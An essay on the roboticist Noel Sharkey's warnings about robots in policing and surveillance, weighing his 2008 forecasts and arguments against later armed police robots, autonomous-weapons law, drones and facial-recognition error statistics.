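# Noel Sharkey on robots and AI in policing and surveillance

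## Who Noel Sharkey is and the 2008 warning about robot policing

Noel Sharkey, born in Belfast in 1948, is emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. He holds a doctorate in psychology, worked at Yale, Stanford, Essex and Exeter, and became known on British television as head judge of *Robot Wars*, a contest between home-made fighting machines. In 2009 he helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human action. In 2015 he and Aimee van Wynsberghe launched the Foundation for Responsible Robotics with more than twenty technology scholars (Parkin, 2015, *Robot revolution raises urgent societal issues not yet addressed by policy*).

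Sharkey is best known for his campaign on weapons, but he has written about policing for almost as long. *Noel Sharkey*, a biographical page from the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, lists policing, border control and surveillance among his subjects since 2006. He later warned about drones, facial recognition and algorithms that help decide what happens to citizens, and in 2019 he called for a moratorium on such algorithms. The 2008 report "2084: Big Robot Is Watching You" gives an early and unusually full account of his reasoning.

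This report uses the arms debate's distinction between remote-controlled and autonomous robots throughout. A person at a distance commands a remote-controlled robot's movements and any force it uses, while an autonomous robot carries out its task by itself once started. In *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*, Sharkey (2008) noted that a human still decided when an armed drone such as the Predator would fire, but that the US armed services planned robots that would find and destroy targets unaided. The military had a practical motive, since one soldier cannot control several robots at once. Sharkey objected that no computer could tell a fighter from a bystander at close quarters, partly because the law of war does not define "civilian" precisely enough to program.

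Most police robots have been remote-controlled, as Paul Scharre, who helped to create US policy on autonomous weapons, told the NPR journalists Shapiro and Scott (2022) in *San Francisco Considers Allowing Law Enforcement Robots to Use Lethal Force*. The robot with which Dallas police killed a gunman in 2016 was remote-controlled too. But "autonomous" can describe how a machine moves or how it uses force, and one doesn't imply the other. A driverless patrol car steers itself but has no weapon, whereas a bomb-disposal robot can deliver an explosive while an officer controls it throughout. The distinction matters less for surveillance, because remote-controlled and autonomous robots and drones all gather data, as the campaign against autonomous weapons Stop Killer Robots observes in its article *Robots in the Age of Digital Surveillance*.

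### The report and its forecasts

Warner Home Video commissioned the report to promote the DVD of *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles*, a television series about killer machines from the future. This is an odd origin for a warning about civil liberties and a reason not to rely on the exact dates, one of which falls neatly a century after Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. But Jacques (2008), in *Robocops set to patrol the streets by 2084*, describes a two-month project behind the report that drew on developments in Japan, China, South Korea, Israel, the US and the UK. Sharkey said in Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) that the military's use of unmanned vehicles to kill had moved him to seek publicity.

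In *Control the robots, control the world*, Goss reports forecasts that crime-fighting machines would stand in trouble spots by 2040, self-driving police cars would appear by 2070, and humanoid robots would police the country by 2082. Jacques gives 2084 for the humanoids. The Press Association story reprinted in Gizmodo's *The Awesome Artificial Face Of Future Crimefighting* has a bolder version of the first forecast, that machines could take over many of the police's crime-fighting tasks by 2040.

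Sharkey said the cars would catch speeding drivers, read their number plates, take the fines from their bank accounts and add penalty points to their licences. The humanoids, he said, would detect guns, knives and explosives, pick out drunks and aggressive behaviour over a wide area, and hold suspects with more strength than any human. ITPro's *Robocops a reality by 2084?* reports that they would not be fully autonomous, and that they would free human officers for other duties by taking on routine work such as drink and drug tests.

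The robots' access to personal data was more important to the argument. According to Jacques, they would identify people instantly using linked databases of every citizen's movements and bank, tax, motoring, shopping and criminal records. Sharkey expected public outrage. He compared the idea with Total Information Awareness and MATRIX, two American systems for pooling personal data against terrorism that had closed after protests about privacy and liberty.

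### Those who control the robots

Network Computing's *Robot Ethics Urged* quotes the report at enough length to set out its argument in steps:

1. Robots can reduce crime. Sharkey calls this "undeniable".
2. They do so by monitoring, checking, tagging and following people, which erodes privacy and civil liberties.
3. Such policing could be of great benefit so long as the authorities are benign, caring and free from error.
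4. Authorities are not reliably any of these things, and "absolute power corrupts".
5. Therefore "those in control of the machines will control society".

Sharkey told reporters that robots could be extremely beneficial to police and citizens under benevolent governments, but that it would be a blow to privacy and human rights if they fell into the wrong hands. He worries about who would give orders to robots that work as intended, and how many people one person could use them to watch or restrain.

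The conclusion goes further than the premises justify. If authorities sometimes abuse their powers, they could also abuse robot policing. But to control a whole society they would have to go almost unchecked, and that does not follow. Sharkey's own examples weaken his case, because public protest closed both Total Information Awareness and MATRIX. A data programme may be easier to shut down than a force of machines already on the streets, but that is a separate claim that would need its own evidence. The argument is much stronger as a warning about what robots make possible where no rules exist.

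Sharkey went on to ask for rules. His December 2008 article in the journal *Science* discusses autonomous weapons and robots that mind children or care for the elderly, but not the police. Sharkey pointed out that parents might leave a child with a robot for hours or even days, that nobody knew the psychological effects, and that the only applicable law was negligence, which no court had yet tested on such a machine. In the closing lines, he described care and war as two problem areas among many and said that public and international discussion should settle policy guidelines "before the guidelines set themselves". The University of Sheffield's press release, *British scientist warns we must protect the vulnerable from robots* (2008), presented this as a call for international guidelines. The call therefore covers policing by extension, although Network Computing read the article and the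 policing report together as one case for regulation.

In The Independent's *Robot wars*, Sharkey said that he wanted guidelines on how people use robots, not the built-in ethical rules that the novelist Isaac Asimov had imagined. Van Wynsberghe made the same point at the launch of their foundation seven years later, telling Parkin that robots "are only as responsible as the humans who build and use them".

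### The forecasts in 2026

Sharkey has made no known general statement on robots in policing and surveillance since 2020, so his view of today's machines is unknown. There are now many of them to compare with the forecasts.

The clearest case is Hangzhou, in eastern China. CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a wheeled robot 1.88 metres tall that works at road junctions from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control. It signals to traffic with jointed arms and uses cameras and radar to spot riders without helmets, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians who cross against the lights, then politely tells them off. The maker, SUPCON, has had 15 of these robots in the city since May 2026 and counts nearly 50 across about eight cities, with close to 200 expected by the end of the year. The robots have not yet replaced the police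 at junctions. People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes a squadron's deputy head directing evening traffic on one side of a crossing while a robot works the other.

Walking humanoids are at an earlier stage. Shenzhen Government Online's *Robot joins police for routine patrol* (2025) shows one, 1.38 metres tall, in police gear beside an officer outside a shopping mall. In October 2026, DEEP Robotics tried out a full-sized model at junctions in Hangzhou. According to InternetUA's *Помічники поліції* (2026), it reminded cyclists of the rules and answered tourists' simple questions in several languages. It issued no fines. Elliott reports in *'Robocops' could patrol Britain's streets within three years, police experts say* that robots in China issue fines as well as warnings, but the more detailed accounts from Hangzhou mention only warnings.

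Self-driving police vehicles have arrived more than forty years early, at least as vehicles. In October 2025, Dubai Police announced the first mission of a self-driving patrol at Global Village, a visitor attraction (Borbon, 2025, *Self-Driving Dubai Police robot 'DPR 02' to be deployed*). The sheriff's office in Miami-Dade, Florida, unveiled a self-driving car the same month. Officials told CBS News that a deputy would stay aboard for the first year and that the car would then patrol independently for about 16 hours a day (*Miami-Dade authorities debut driverless police car to patrol neighborhoods*). But the car was not yet active in the field in January 2026, and a partner in the organisation that donated it said that it "cannot and will not pull over a vehicle or issue tickets" (WLRN, 2026, *Nation’s first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service*). Even in the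 later phase, the car would keep to fixed routes and an on-duty deputy could take over remotely.

Driving is no longer the obstacle to a robot police car, since Waymo's driverless taxis were already taking passengers in Miami that same January. Lu's *From China to the Gulf* describes taxis in Abu Dhabi that have run without a safety driver since November 2025, and the Dubai Media Office announced the official start of another driverless fleet, with public service to follow in early 2026. The Miami police car can read a number plate and consult police databases, but it lacks the legal power to punish anyone, whereas Sharkey's car of 2070 detects the offence, identifies the driver, takes the money and marks the licence.

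So Sharkey was far too cautious about the machinery, and his account of the authority robots would have is still a forecast. Others now expect it to come true much sooner than he did. Ivan Sun, a criminologist at the University of Delaware, spoke about robot policing at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Phoenix. According to Elliott, Sun expects humanoid officers to be on full patrol in China within three to five years and in Western countries soon after, chasing suspects for miles and spotting weapons from 100 metres. Nothing on the streets of Hangzhou comes near this. Mulgan (2026), in *Robots are questions as well as answers*, takes China's robot traffic police into account and still sees a wide gap between the promise of robots and what they achieve.

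### How the argument stands up

Early hardware does not settle whether Sharkey was right about power. That depends on the premises, and some have fared better than others.

The least secure claim is that robots cut crime, which Sharkey thought undeniable. SUPCON credits its robots with helping to reduce helmetless riding and stop-line offences by more than 40 per cent, but CP24 notes that Reuters could not verify the figures and that the Hangzhou traffic police did not reply to questions. Knightscope, an American maker of patrol robots, claims in WORLD's *Policing robots make the rounds* that its machines lowered crime reports by 46 per cent in Huntington Park, California, between 2018 and 2019. A one-year change in a single city could have many causes, and Knightscope has a commercial interest in crediting its robots. If the benefit turns out to be small, Sharkey's worry still applies, because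 the public would be giving up privacy for less in return.

He was more accurate in expecting that robots would police by watching. The Miami car carries all-round cameras, a plate reader and a drone, and streams video to a command centre. The Dubai patrol runs software to recognise people, vehicles and suspicious activity in real time, according to the deployment announcement in Robotics and Automation News (2025). Hangzhou is a partial exception because its robot aims to give riders timely reminders instead of penalties, which doesn't require identifying them. It still has cameras, though, and a change of software or policy could put them to other uses. The Miami car connects to law enforcement records, but these fall far short of the merged database, which would include bank accounts and tax returns.

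One reason Sharkey fears police robots is that the authorities are unreliable. Articles in two American law journals draw nearly the opposite lesson from that unreliability. *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026) argues that fewer face-to-face encounters would reduce misconduct by human officers, and proposes model rules on responsible use, accountability and openness. *Policing Police Robots* considers robots able to use coercive force, and accepts that they might make an arrest safer for the suspect but insists on regulation.

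This is a serious objection, because human officers also make mistakes, but it addresses a somewhat different fear. Replacing an officer with a robot may well remove that officer's bad temper or prejudice from a roadside stop. It also removes someone who might refuse an unlawful order, and gives more power to whoever commands the robots. Regulation could limit that power, as both articles hope and Sharkey himself asked, if the government is willing to follow its own rules.

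Sharkey wrote in the report that there was "absolutely no evidence" of machines becoming more intelligent than they had been 30 years earlier. This is no longer true, as machines now drive taxis through city traffic and answer tourists in several languages. He used the claim to dismiss the fear of super-intelligent robots taking over. The argument about control depends only on machines being able to watch, identify and restrain people on somebody's behalf, and more capable machines do all of that better.

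Sharkey had another argument, which does depend on how intelligent the machines are. He told The Independent that robots were "not much brighter than the average washing machine, and that's the problem", and that he would not have had these concerns if he had expected them to surpass human intelligence. He was talking about robots left in charge of children, the elderly or a weapon, where the danger is a stupid machine doing a job that requires judgement. That objection has to be reassessed as the machines improve. The argument about control instead assumes that robots do what their controllers tell them. A capable machine that did something else would pose the problem that Sharkey set aside in 2008, for reasons that no longer hold.

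## Armed police robots and drones

On 7 July 2016, gunman Micah Johnson shot dead five police officers at a protest in Dallas. When negotiations broke down, police attached explosives to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards him and killed him with the blast. Liedtke and Fowler (2016) reported that security experts and law enforcement officials could not recall an earlier case of police killing someone this way. A grand jury later ruled that the decision was justified, according to Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*.

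Sharkey wrote about the killing in the Guardian that month. He accepted that it was probably legal but worried about what might follow. He argued that using force from a distance may dehumanise it, that police who own armed machines will be tempted to use them on protesters, and that emergency powers are hard to withdraw. He also warned that criminals or enemies could hack the machines, and that autonomous weapons built for war may end up in domestic use. The robots he described in the 2008 report watched and restrained people, while those he now discussed could also wound and kill.

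Sharkey had already objected to a drone with less-lethal weapons. In 2014 the South African company Desert Wolf was selling the Skunk, a drone that fires pepper-spray pellets at crowds, and Sharkey feared that the authorities would use it to suppress protest. The company said the drone would prevent another Marikana, the 2012 massacre in which South African police shot dead 34 striking miners. In 2015 North Dakota passed a law that bars lethal weapons on police drones but does not bar less-lethal ones such as Tasers and pepper spray, which are meant to subdue people but can kill. In 2019 Sharkey was concerned about Roborder, an EU-funded project to patrol borders with swarms of drones and other unmanned vehicles. It was a surveillance project, and the fear was that somebody would later add weapons.

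Desert Wolf was right that pepper spray from a drone is better than rifle fire, but the drone only helps if police send it where they would otherwise have used rifles. If they also send it to crowds they would have left alone, more people get hurt. Much of the dispute over armed robots is about whether police would use them in place of more harmful force or in addition to it.

### The case for armed robots

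*Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) collects the arguments for robots that can use force. Officers out of danger are less frightened and may judge better. They can hold fire when it is unclear whether a suspect is a threat, which gives negotiators time to work. They may also be able to choose a weaker weapon, such as a Taser. Tasers work only at fairly close range, so officers facing a gunman often can't risk using one, but a robot can go near him.

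Robots have made some confrontations safer. In 2016 a robot with a claw took the gun from a barricaded suspect in Los Angeles County. Sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County used a drone carrying a magnet to disarm a man during a standoff, according to *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026). Isaacs and his co-authors describe a drone operator in Chula Vista, California, who saw that a man reported to be waving a gun was holding a lighter, and told the officers on their way to him. None of these machines carried a weapon, so the cases support using robots to keep officers at a distance, which is different from arming the robots.

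Defenders of armed robots have a better example in Lubbock, Texas. In 2024 a police robot there sprayed tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he fled, its operators drove it on top of him and pinned him down. This may well have been less dangerous than sending in armed officers, though nobody can know what the officers would have done.

The legal case for the Dallas killing is also strong. American police may use deadly force against someone who threatens to kill or seriously injure them or others, and the test doesn't depend on the type of weapon. Matt Scherer, writing for the Future of Life Institute (2016) four days after the shootings, thought the police had met this standard. The criminologist David Klinger, in Scientific American's *Are Robots Still Just "Tools" When They Are Used to Kill?*, saw no problem with the tactic either. Brookings' *Lethal robot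 marks a shift in policing tactics* is more guarded, allowing deadly robots a niche in combat-like exchanges but little place in regular police work.

However, Isaacs and colleagues point out that police rules on force assume an officer who is at the scene and may fear for his or her safety. A robot's operator has no such fear. The safer the robot makes the police, the less they can claim self-defence and the more they have to justify force by the danger to other people. Johnson had just killed five officers and was still armed, so force was easier to justify on that ground in Dallas than it would be in most standoffs.

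Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who also campaigns against autonomous weapons, pointed out that the Dallas robot was not an autonomous weapon. Sharkey's worries about distance, protests, emergency powers and hacking apply equally to a machine controlled by a person. Only his worry about weapons built for war applies solely to autonomous machines.

### The record since 2016

No second killing by an American police robot has come to light. Fortune (2023) described disputes over armed police robots as largely theoretical. It found that police buy few, if any, robots already fitted with weapons, though officers can easily attach bombs or rifles. No federal agency tracks how the country's more than 18,000 police departments use these robots. Police could easily use one to spray tear gas without drawing national attention, though probably not to kill someone.

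San Francisco nearly made the tactic improvised in Dallas official policy. On 29 November 2022 its Board of Supervisors voted eight to three to let police use remote-controlled robots for deadly force in extreme incidents. A week later, after a public outcry, it banned such use. Gordon Mar, one of the supervisors who changed sides, had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). The Robot Report described the ban as temporary and said the question would return to a committee. In 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, still cited the ban as a precedent but considered it inadequate. It argued that a good policy would cover drones as well as robots, and would rule out pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers along with deadly force.

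This counts a little against Sharkey's claim that powers are hard to withdraw, but the supervisors withdrew a permission that was only a week old and that the police had not yet used. Taking armed robots away from a force that had relied on them for years would be a much better test, and there is no clear American example of such a force. No report has emerged of police in North Dakota using the freedom that the 2015 law left them.

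For now, companies restrain American police more than laws do. Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced in 2022 that it would develop a Taser drone to stop mass shooters, although its own AI ethics board had rejected the idea. Axon paused the work after a backlash. Isaacs and colleagues note that Axon later bought a company whose drones can carry a device that fires five 165-decibel bursts of sound, louder than a handgun. Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers have pledged not to arm their products, but Ghost Robotics has displayed a robot with a firearm.

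Companies can change such promises when the market or the mood changes. Adam Bry, the chief executive of Skydio, which supplies drones to many American police forces, said on a podcast in 2026 that it was "ultimately misguided" for a company to ban particular uses. EFF took this to mean that Skydio would not restrict its customers. But Bry was answering a question about the military, so applying his answer to police is an inference.

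EFF names no American police force with armed drones in 2026. Its nearest example is Campus Guardian Angel, a private company that planned trials in schools in Georgia and Florida that autumn. The company's drones are designed to swarm around a school shooter, crash into him and spray him with irritants. EFF objects that the demonstrations use stationary dummies in tidy surroundings, and that a gunman who fires at a small moving drone could hit children running away behind it. Successful trials could make armed drones seem normal to police too, but that hasn't happened yet.

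Sharkey's prediction about protests has come true outside the United States, where Isaacs and colleagues report that police have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers who were marching towards Delhi. They were also firing tear gas from the ground, so the drones seem to have added to the force used rather than replaced something worse. This one campaign shows that the temptation is real, but not that every police force will give in to it.

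The evidence that distance dehumanises force is weaker and comes mainly from war, where the rules and targets differ from those in policing. Isaacs and colleagues quote a military drone pilot who compared the job to a video game. They also suggest that when several people share a decision from far away, each may feel less responsible for it. But they accept that a group of officers in a calm room might make better decisions than one frightened officer in a doorway, and they call for more research.

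A simpler reason to expect police to overuse armed robots is that they make deadly force easier to apply and less risky for officers, as Stanley (2016) argued in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police* for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Stanley also argued that the robots will become cheaper and more common. Peter Asaro, who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Sharkey, similarly said in Stanford CIS's *The ethics of a police robot bomb* that once police have such weapons, they have the opportunity to use them in many other situations. This is plausible even if no one becomes callous. But American police have had bomb-disposal robots for decades and the example of Dallas for ten years, and they have not regularly used robots as weapons.

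The fear that police robots could be hacked is reasonable, though there is no known case in American policing. Accidents are better documented. In 2011, according to Governing, a San Francisco police robot dropped some antique grenades and ran over them, but none exploded. Hacking or an accident would be more dangerous if the robot were armed.

The prediction that police will acquire autonomous weapons built for war also remains conjecture. Police do get military equipment, such as the surveillance balloons EFF cites. But people controlled the robots in Dallas and Lubbock, and none of the American cases involved a machine that chose its own target.

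### The treaty gap

If police acquired autonomous weapons, the treaty that Sharkey has campaigned for might not cover their use. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations agreement that restricts particular weapons in armed conflict. A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. The treaty on chemical weapons already has such a gap, since it forbids armies to fight with tear gas but lets police use it on crowds.

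Policing falls instead under human rights law, which applies in peace as well as war. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sets out the conditions for lawful force by police:

- Force must be necessary to achieve a legitimate aim.
- It must be in proportion to the threat.
- Lethal force must be a last resort to protect life.

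These rules are stricter than the laws of war. A soldier may shoot an enemy fighter who poses no immediate danger, but a police officer may not shoot a suspect who poses none. An autonomous weapon could therefore follow the laws of war and still be unlawful for police to use.

Human Rights Watch doubts that any autonomous weapon could meet the police standard. A machine might mistake a walking stick for a gun, or a protester's mock weapon for a real one, and it could not calm a frightened person as an officer can. The organisation describes a test in which an AI model would have used force on a person moving backwards in a wheelchair. More data only increased the model's confidence that the wheelchair should be going forwards.

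Human Rights Watch thinks it unlikely that a machine could ever understand people as well as a human does. That argument may date quickly, because machines have improved fast at interpreting scenes and holding conversations. Its argument from dignity, that a machine cannot respect the value of the life it takes, is less likely to become dated because it applies however accurately the machine aims.

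In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly without meaningful human intervention. In 2024 a UN special rapporteur asked states to pledge not to use autonomous weapons at home. Neither the committee's authoritative reading of existing law nor the rapporteur's request has the force of a new treaty with its own prohibitions. Human Rights Watch wants such a treaty to refer to the "use of force" in general, which would cover both police and soldiers.

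Bonnie Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch in September 2026, urged states to adopt a draft text on lethal autonomous weapons (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). She welcomed its mention of "applicable international law", which leaves room for human rights law, but wanted the text to name human rights law and to ban autonomous weapons that target people. She was willing to leave those changes to later negotiations.

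No such negotiations will begin for some time. At the convention's review conference in November, 98 states supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that talks will continue until 2028. In the meantime, national and local laws will have to govern police robots.

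### Who answers for the harm

In Dallas it was clear who was responsible. *Policing Police Robots* recounts that the police chief, David Brown, decided to end the standoff this way. His officers carried out the decision, and a grand jury reviewed it. An autonomous weapon might leave an accountability gap, in which a machine does harm and no person or organization can fairly be held responsible.

Human Rights Watch reaches this conclusion by ruling out each party that might be held responsible. Punishing the machine makes no sense. A police commander is responsible for officers' unlawful force if he or she knew or should have known about it and failed to act. That rule would be hard to apply to the machine's operator, who often could not foresee what it would do and could not discipline it afterwards. Programmers and manufacturers have little control over a weapon once the police have it.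 American law also shields many defence contractors from lawsuits, and victims may lack the money or technical information to sue. Anyone who used such a weapon with the clear intention of killing unlawfully could still face prosecution, so the gap concerns harm that nobody intended or foresaw.

The argument is strongest as a criticism of existing law. A legislature could make a police force pay for all harm done by its autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone foresaw it, and courts might treat releasing an unpredictable weapon into a crowd as reckless in itself. Victims could then get compensation more easily, but compensation alone would not fully satisfy Human Rights Watch, which thinks victims are also owed the punishment of those responsible.

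In the United States, a doctrine called qualified immunity protects police from lawsuits unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Isaacs and colleagues expect this doctrine to leave serious harms from autonomous weapons without a legal remedy because the weapons are new. The same reasoning could apply to the first uses of any new robot weapon, even one that an officer controls remotely.

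### A ban or rules

EFF wants to ban police from arming any robot or drone, whether a person or a computer controls it and whether it fires bullets or tear gas. After the San Francisco vote, Stanley also argued in *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots* (2022) that police should not use robots for violence. An earlier bill in New York City would have stopped police there from using or threatening to use armed robots. In *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021), Human Rights Watch recommended the bill as a model for other governments.

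The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, offers detailed rules instead. Its framework, *Police Robots*, has sections on accountability, force and surveillance. Under the rules in *Accountability*, human operators would decide where a robot patrols and how it deals with people, and the system would automatically log their commands. Police would have to disclose each deployment. Outside officials would audit them, and people harmed by violations might be able to sue. Vendors would also need a way to disable robots that police used unlawfully, the opposite of the hands-off approach Bry defended.

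Both sides would stop police forces from arming robots today, but the Policing Project might change its position given new evidence. Isaacs, who directs technology policy there, told Governing that his team supports a moratorium until there is far more research. Under the framework, robots should not use lethal or less-lethal force, and should touch people only in limited circumstances such as a rescue.

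Isaacs and colleagues give a practical reason to prefer rules to a ban. If police had to leave an armed robot unused while a gunman killed people, the public might demand that lawmakers hastily scrap the ban, and the result could be worse than careful regulation from the start. They therefore also propose standards for places that insist on allowing robot force. Lawmakers might permit it only where a less-lethal weapon would replace a lethal one. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved its use, and an independent public review would follow. Those conditions would do much to ensure that robots replace worse force instead of adding to it. Critics of this approach worry that rules make the technology respectable, and a supervisor's approval is a weak safeguard if supervisors always give it.

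Few American lawmakers have chosen either course. Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* on 30 November that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. This is slightly overstated, since North Dakota at least bars lethal weapons on drones, but Americans have little protection. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill against armed robots because he thought police sometimes need remote-controlled robots to use less-lethal force.

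The Massachusetts House of Representatives went further, voting 155 to 1 for a bill that would make it a crime to manufacture, sell, possess or operate an armed robot, with a prison sentence of at least 18 months. But the Daily Hampshire Gazette reports that police could still use such robots for bomb disposal or against imminent threats. Johnson was arguably an imminent threat, so the bill might well have allowed the Dallas killing, which the Policing Project's moratorium would have prohibited.

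## Surveillance by drone and facial recognition

Most police drones carry cameras, not weapons. Sharkey was already writing about such machines in 2010, when their use by criminals worried him as much as their use by police. In *The Coming Robot Crime Wave*, Sharkey, Goodman and Ross (2010) noted that small helicopters already carried out surveillance in the UK and that Predator drones patrolled the US border with Mexico. They expected criminals to copy this equipment cheaply, because a disposable machine doesn't have to be safe or robust. Their examples include a miniature helicopter that flies through an office window to swap a flash drive, and robots that deal drugs and destroy the stash if anyone tries to seize them.

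Sharkey proposed practical remedies with Marc Goodman, who had run the Los Angeles police's internet unit, and Nick Ross, a broadcaster who had founded an institute of crime science. Police can catch a robot without catching its owner, and robots leave no fingerprints or DNA, so the three wanted police to build databases for tracing robots and engineers to put identifying clues into parts and software.

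Some of this had come true by 2018, when Sharkey co-wrote the report "Drones in the Service of Society" for the Foundation for Responsible Robotics. In *Drone report*, Hudson (2018) writes that people had already used drones to smuggle drugs into prisons and to spy on police investigations. Sharkey said that drone law was in "chaos" and that the authorities had let the genie out of the bottle, with hundreds of thousands of drones flying across the UK. The report called for stricter data protection, since drones collect information about bystanders, and for operators to consider human rights before a launch.

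The report was also the most favourable thing Sharkey had written about drones. Barton (2018), in *New report highlights how drones can be used for good of society*, lists its five areas of benefit as humanitarian aid, environmental protection, the emergency services, journalism and activism. Sharkey said that "we mustn't throw the baby out with the bathwater". The emergency uses include finding missing people, which police do, but the list does not include watching crowds or suspects.

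The complaint about chaos was partly about hobbyists, and new UK rules that year covered them. The rules barred flights above 400 feet or within a kilometre of an airport boundary, and owners of all but the lightest drones would have to register. Registration makes a drone easier to trace, which was an aim of the 2010 article, but it doesn't limit what the police may film.

British police have since begun using drones routinely. In 2025 the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, began testing drones that fly to emergency calls ahead of officers. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that the force is now expanding its use of both drones and live facial recognition. The two technologies may soon be combined, which would make drones much more powerful by letting them identify the people they film. William Webster, the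 official who oversees police use of biometrics and cameras, expects facial recognition to spread to drones and body-worn video, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026).

### The Dublin lecture

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of face images of wanted people. Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment, that the software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to the faces on the watchlist. If a score reaches a preset threshold, officers receive an alert and compare the two images themselves. Otherwise, the system deletes the numbers at once.

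Sharkey attacked facial recognition in a lecture in Dublin in April 2019, summarised in UCD's *Are robots out to get us?* (2019). He said that in the laboratory it was 98 per cent accurate for a clean-shaven white man, but that it often mistook women for men and became less accurate as skin got darker. When British police tried it on crowds, he said, at best 5 per cent of their matches were right, and only 2 per cent at the Notting Hill Carnival, London's Afro-Caribbean street festival. He added that American campaigners had run the software on every member of Congress and it had matched 28 of them to criminals.

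The remark about women and darker skin resembles the findings of *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that tested three commercial programs for classifying a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Identifying someone is a different task, since a program could misclassify a woman as a man and still match her to her own passport photograph. The study gave good reason to suspect that identification was biased too, but did not measure it.

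The test on Congress did involve identification. In July 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and got 28 false matches, a disproportionate number of them people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80 per cent, and that it recommended 99 per cent for police work. This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of what the software can do, but a poor defence of the product, because police forces could also leave the default in place.

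The figures for British police come from *Face Off*, a 2018 report by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, which obtained them through freedom of information requests. On average, 95 per cent of matches were wrong across the forces it covered. South Wales Police did slightly better, with 9 per cent right, and the Met did worst, with under 2 per cent right across all its trials. Either Sharkey or the university's write-up therefore mistook the average for the best result and the Met's overall figure for its Carnival figure, though the correct figures are nearly as bad for the police.

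### What the 95 per cent measures

Sharkey explained the figure by saying that "95% of people they're pulling out of crowds are innocent". The figure is the share of alerts that were false, meaning that the software matched someone to the wrong person on the watchlist. Officers can dismiss an alert without stopping anyone, so the share of people stopped who were innocent may differ. The figure also does not mean that the software wrongly flags 95 per cent of passers-by. The false positive rate, which is the share of people who should not be flagged but are, can be tiny even when most alerts are wrong.

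Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the software detects 16 of those 20. The number of false alerts depends on how many of the other 99,980 people the software wrongly flags.

| False positive rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | 16 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 16 | 62% |
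| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 16 | 94% |

In the first row, the software is right about 99.9 per cent of innocent passers-by, yet six out of seven alerts are wrong because wanted people are so rare in the crowd. The software used in the 2018 trials could therefore have been right about most faces and still produced mostly false alerts. The results were still bad, because an officer who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right, and almost all the alerts in those trials were wrong.

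By the same arithmetic, a very accurate system can still achieve nothing. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that rail police in London spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. One error in half a million is an excellent false positive rate, but the system was of little use if hardly anyone on the watchlist took those trains.

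### Errors and bias in the newer figures

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, its annual report for September 2024 to September 2025, records 10 false alerts among more than three million faces, or 0.0003 per cent. This figure is not comparable with the 95 per cent from 2018, which is a share of alerts rather than faces. But the false share of alerts, the measure Sharkey used, has also fallen sharply. The year's deployments led to 962 arrests, so even if no other alert was correct, about 99 per cent were right. SW Londoner found from deployment records that the false share of alerts fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025.

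These figures don't include the wanted people who walked past undetected, and nobody can count them in a real crowd. A police force can always reduce false alerts by raising the match threshold, which is better for passers-by but means missing more of the people it is looking for.

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged were black. The Met called the sample very small and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If the share was 30 per cent and the software treated everyone alike, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 600 times. If it was half, that would happen about once in 18. The Met's reassurance therefore holds only if the crowd was about half black or something other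 than the software explains the imbalance. One plausible explanation is that a watchlist with many black faces on it creates more chances of a false match to black passers-by, though they would still bear most of the mistakes.

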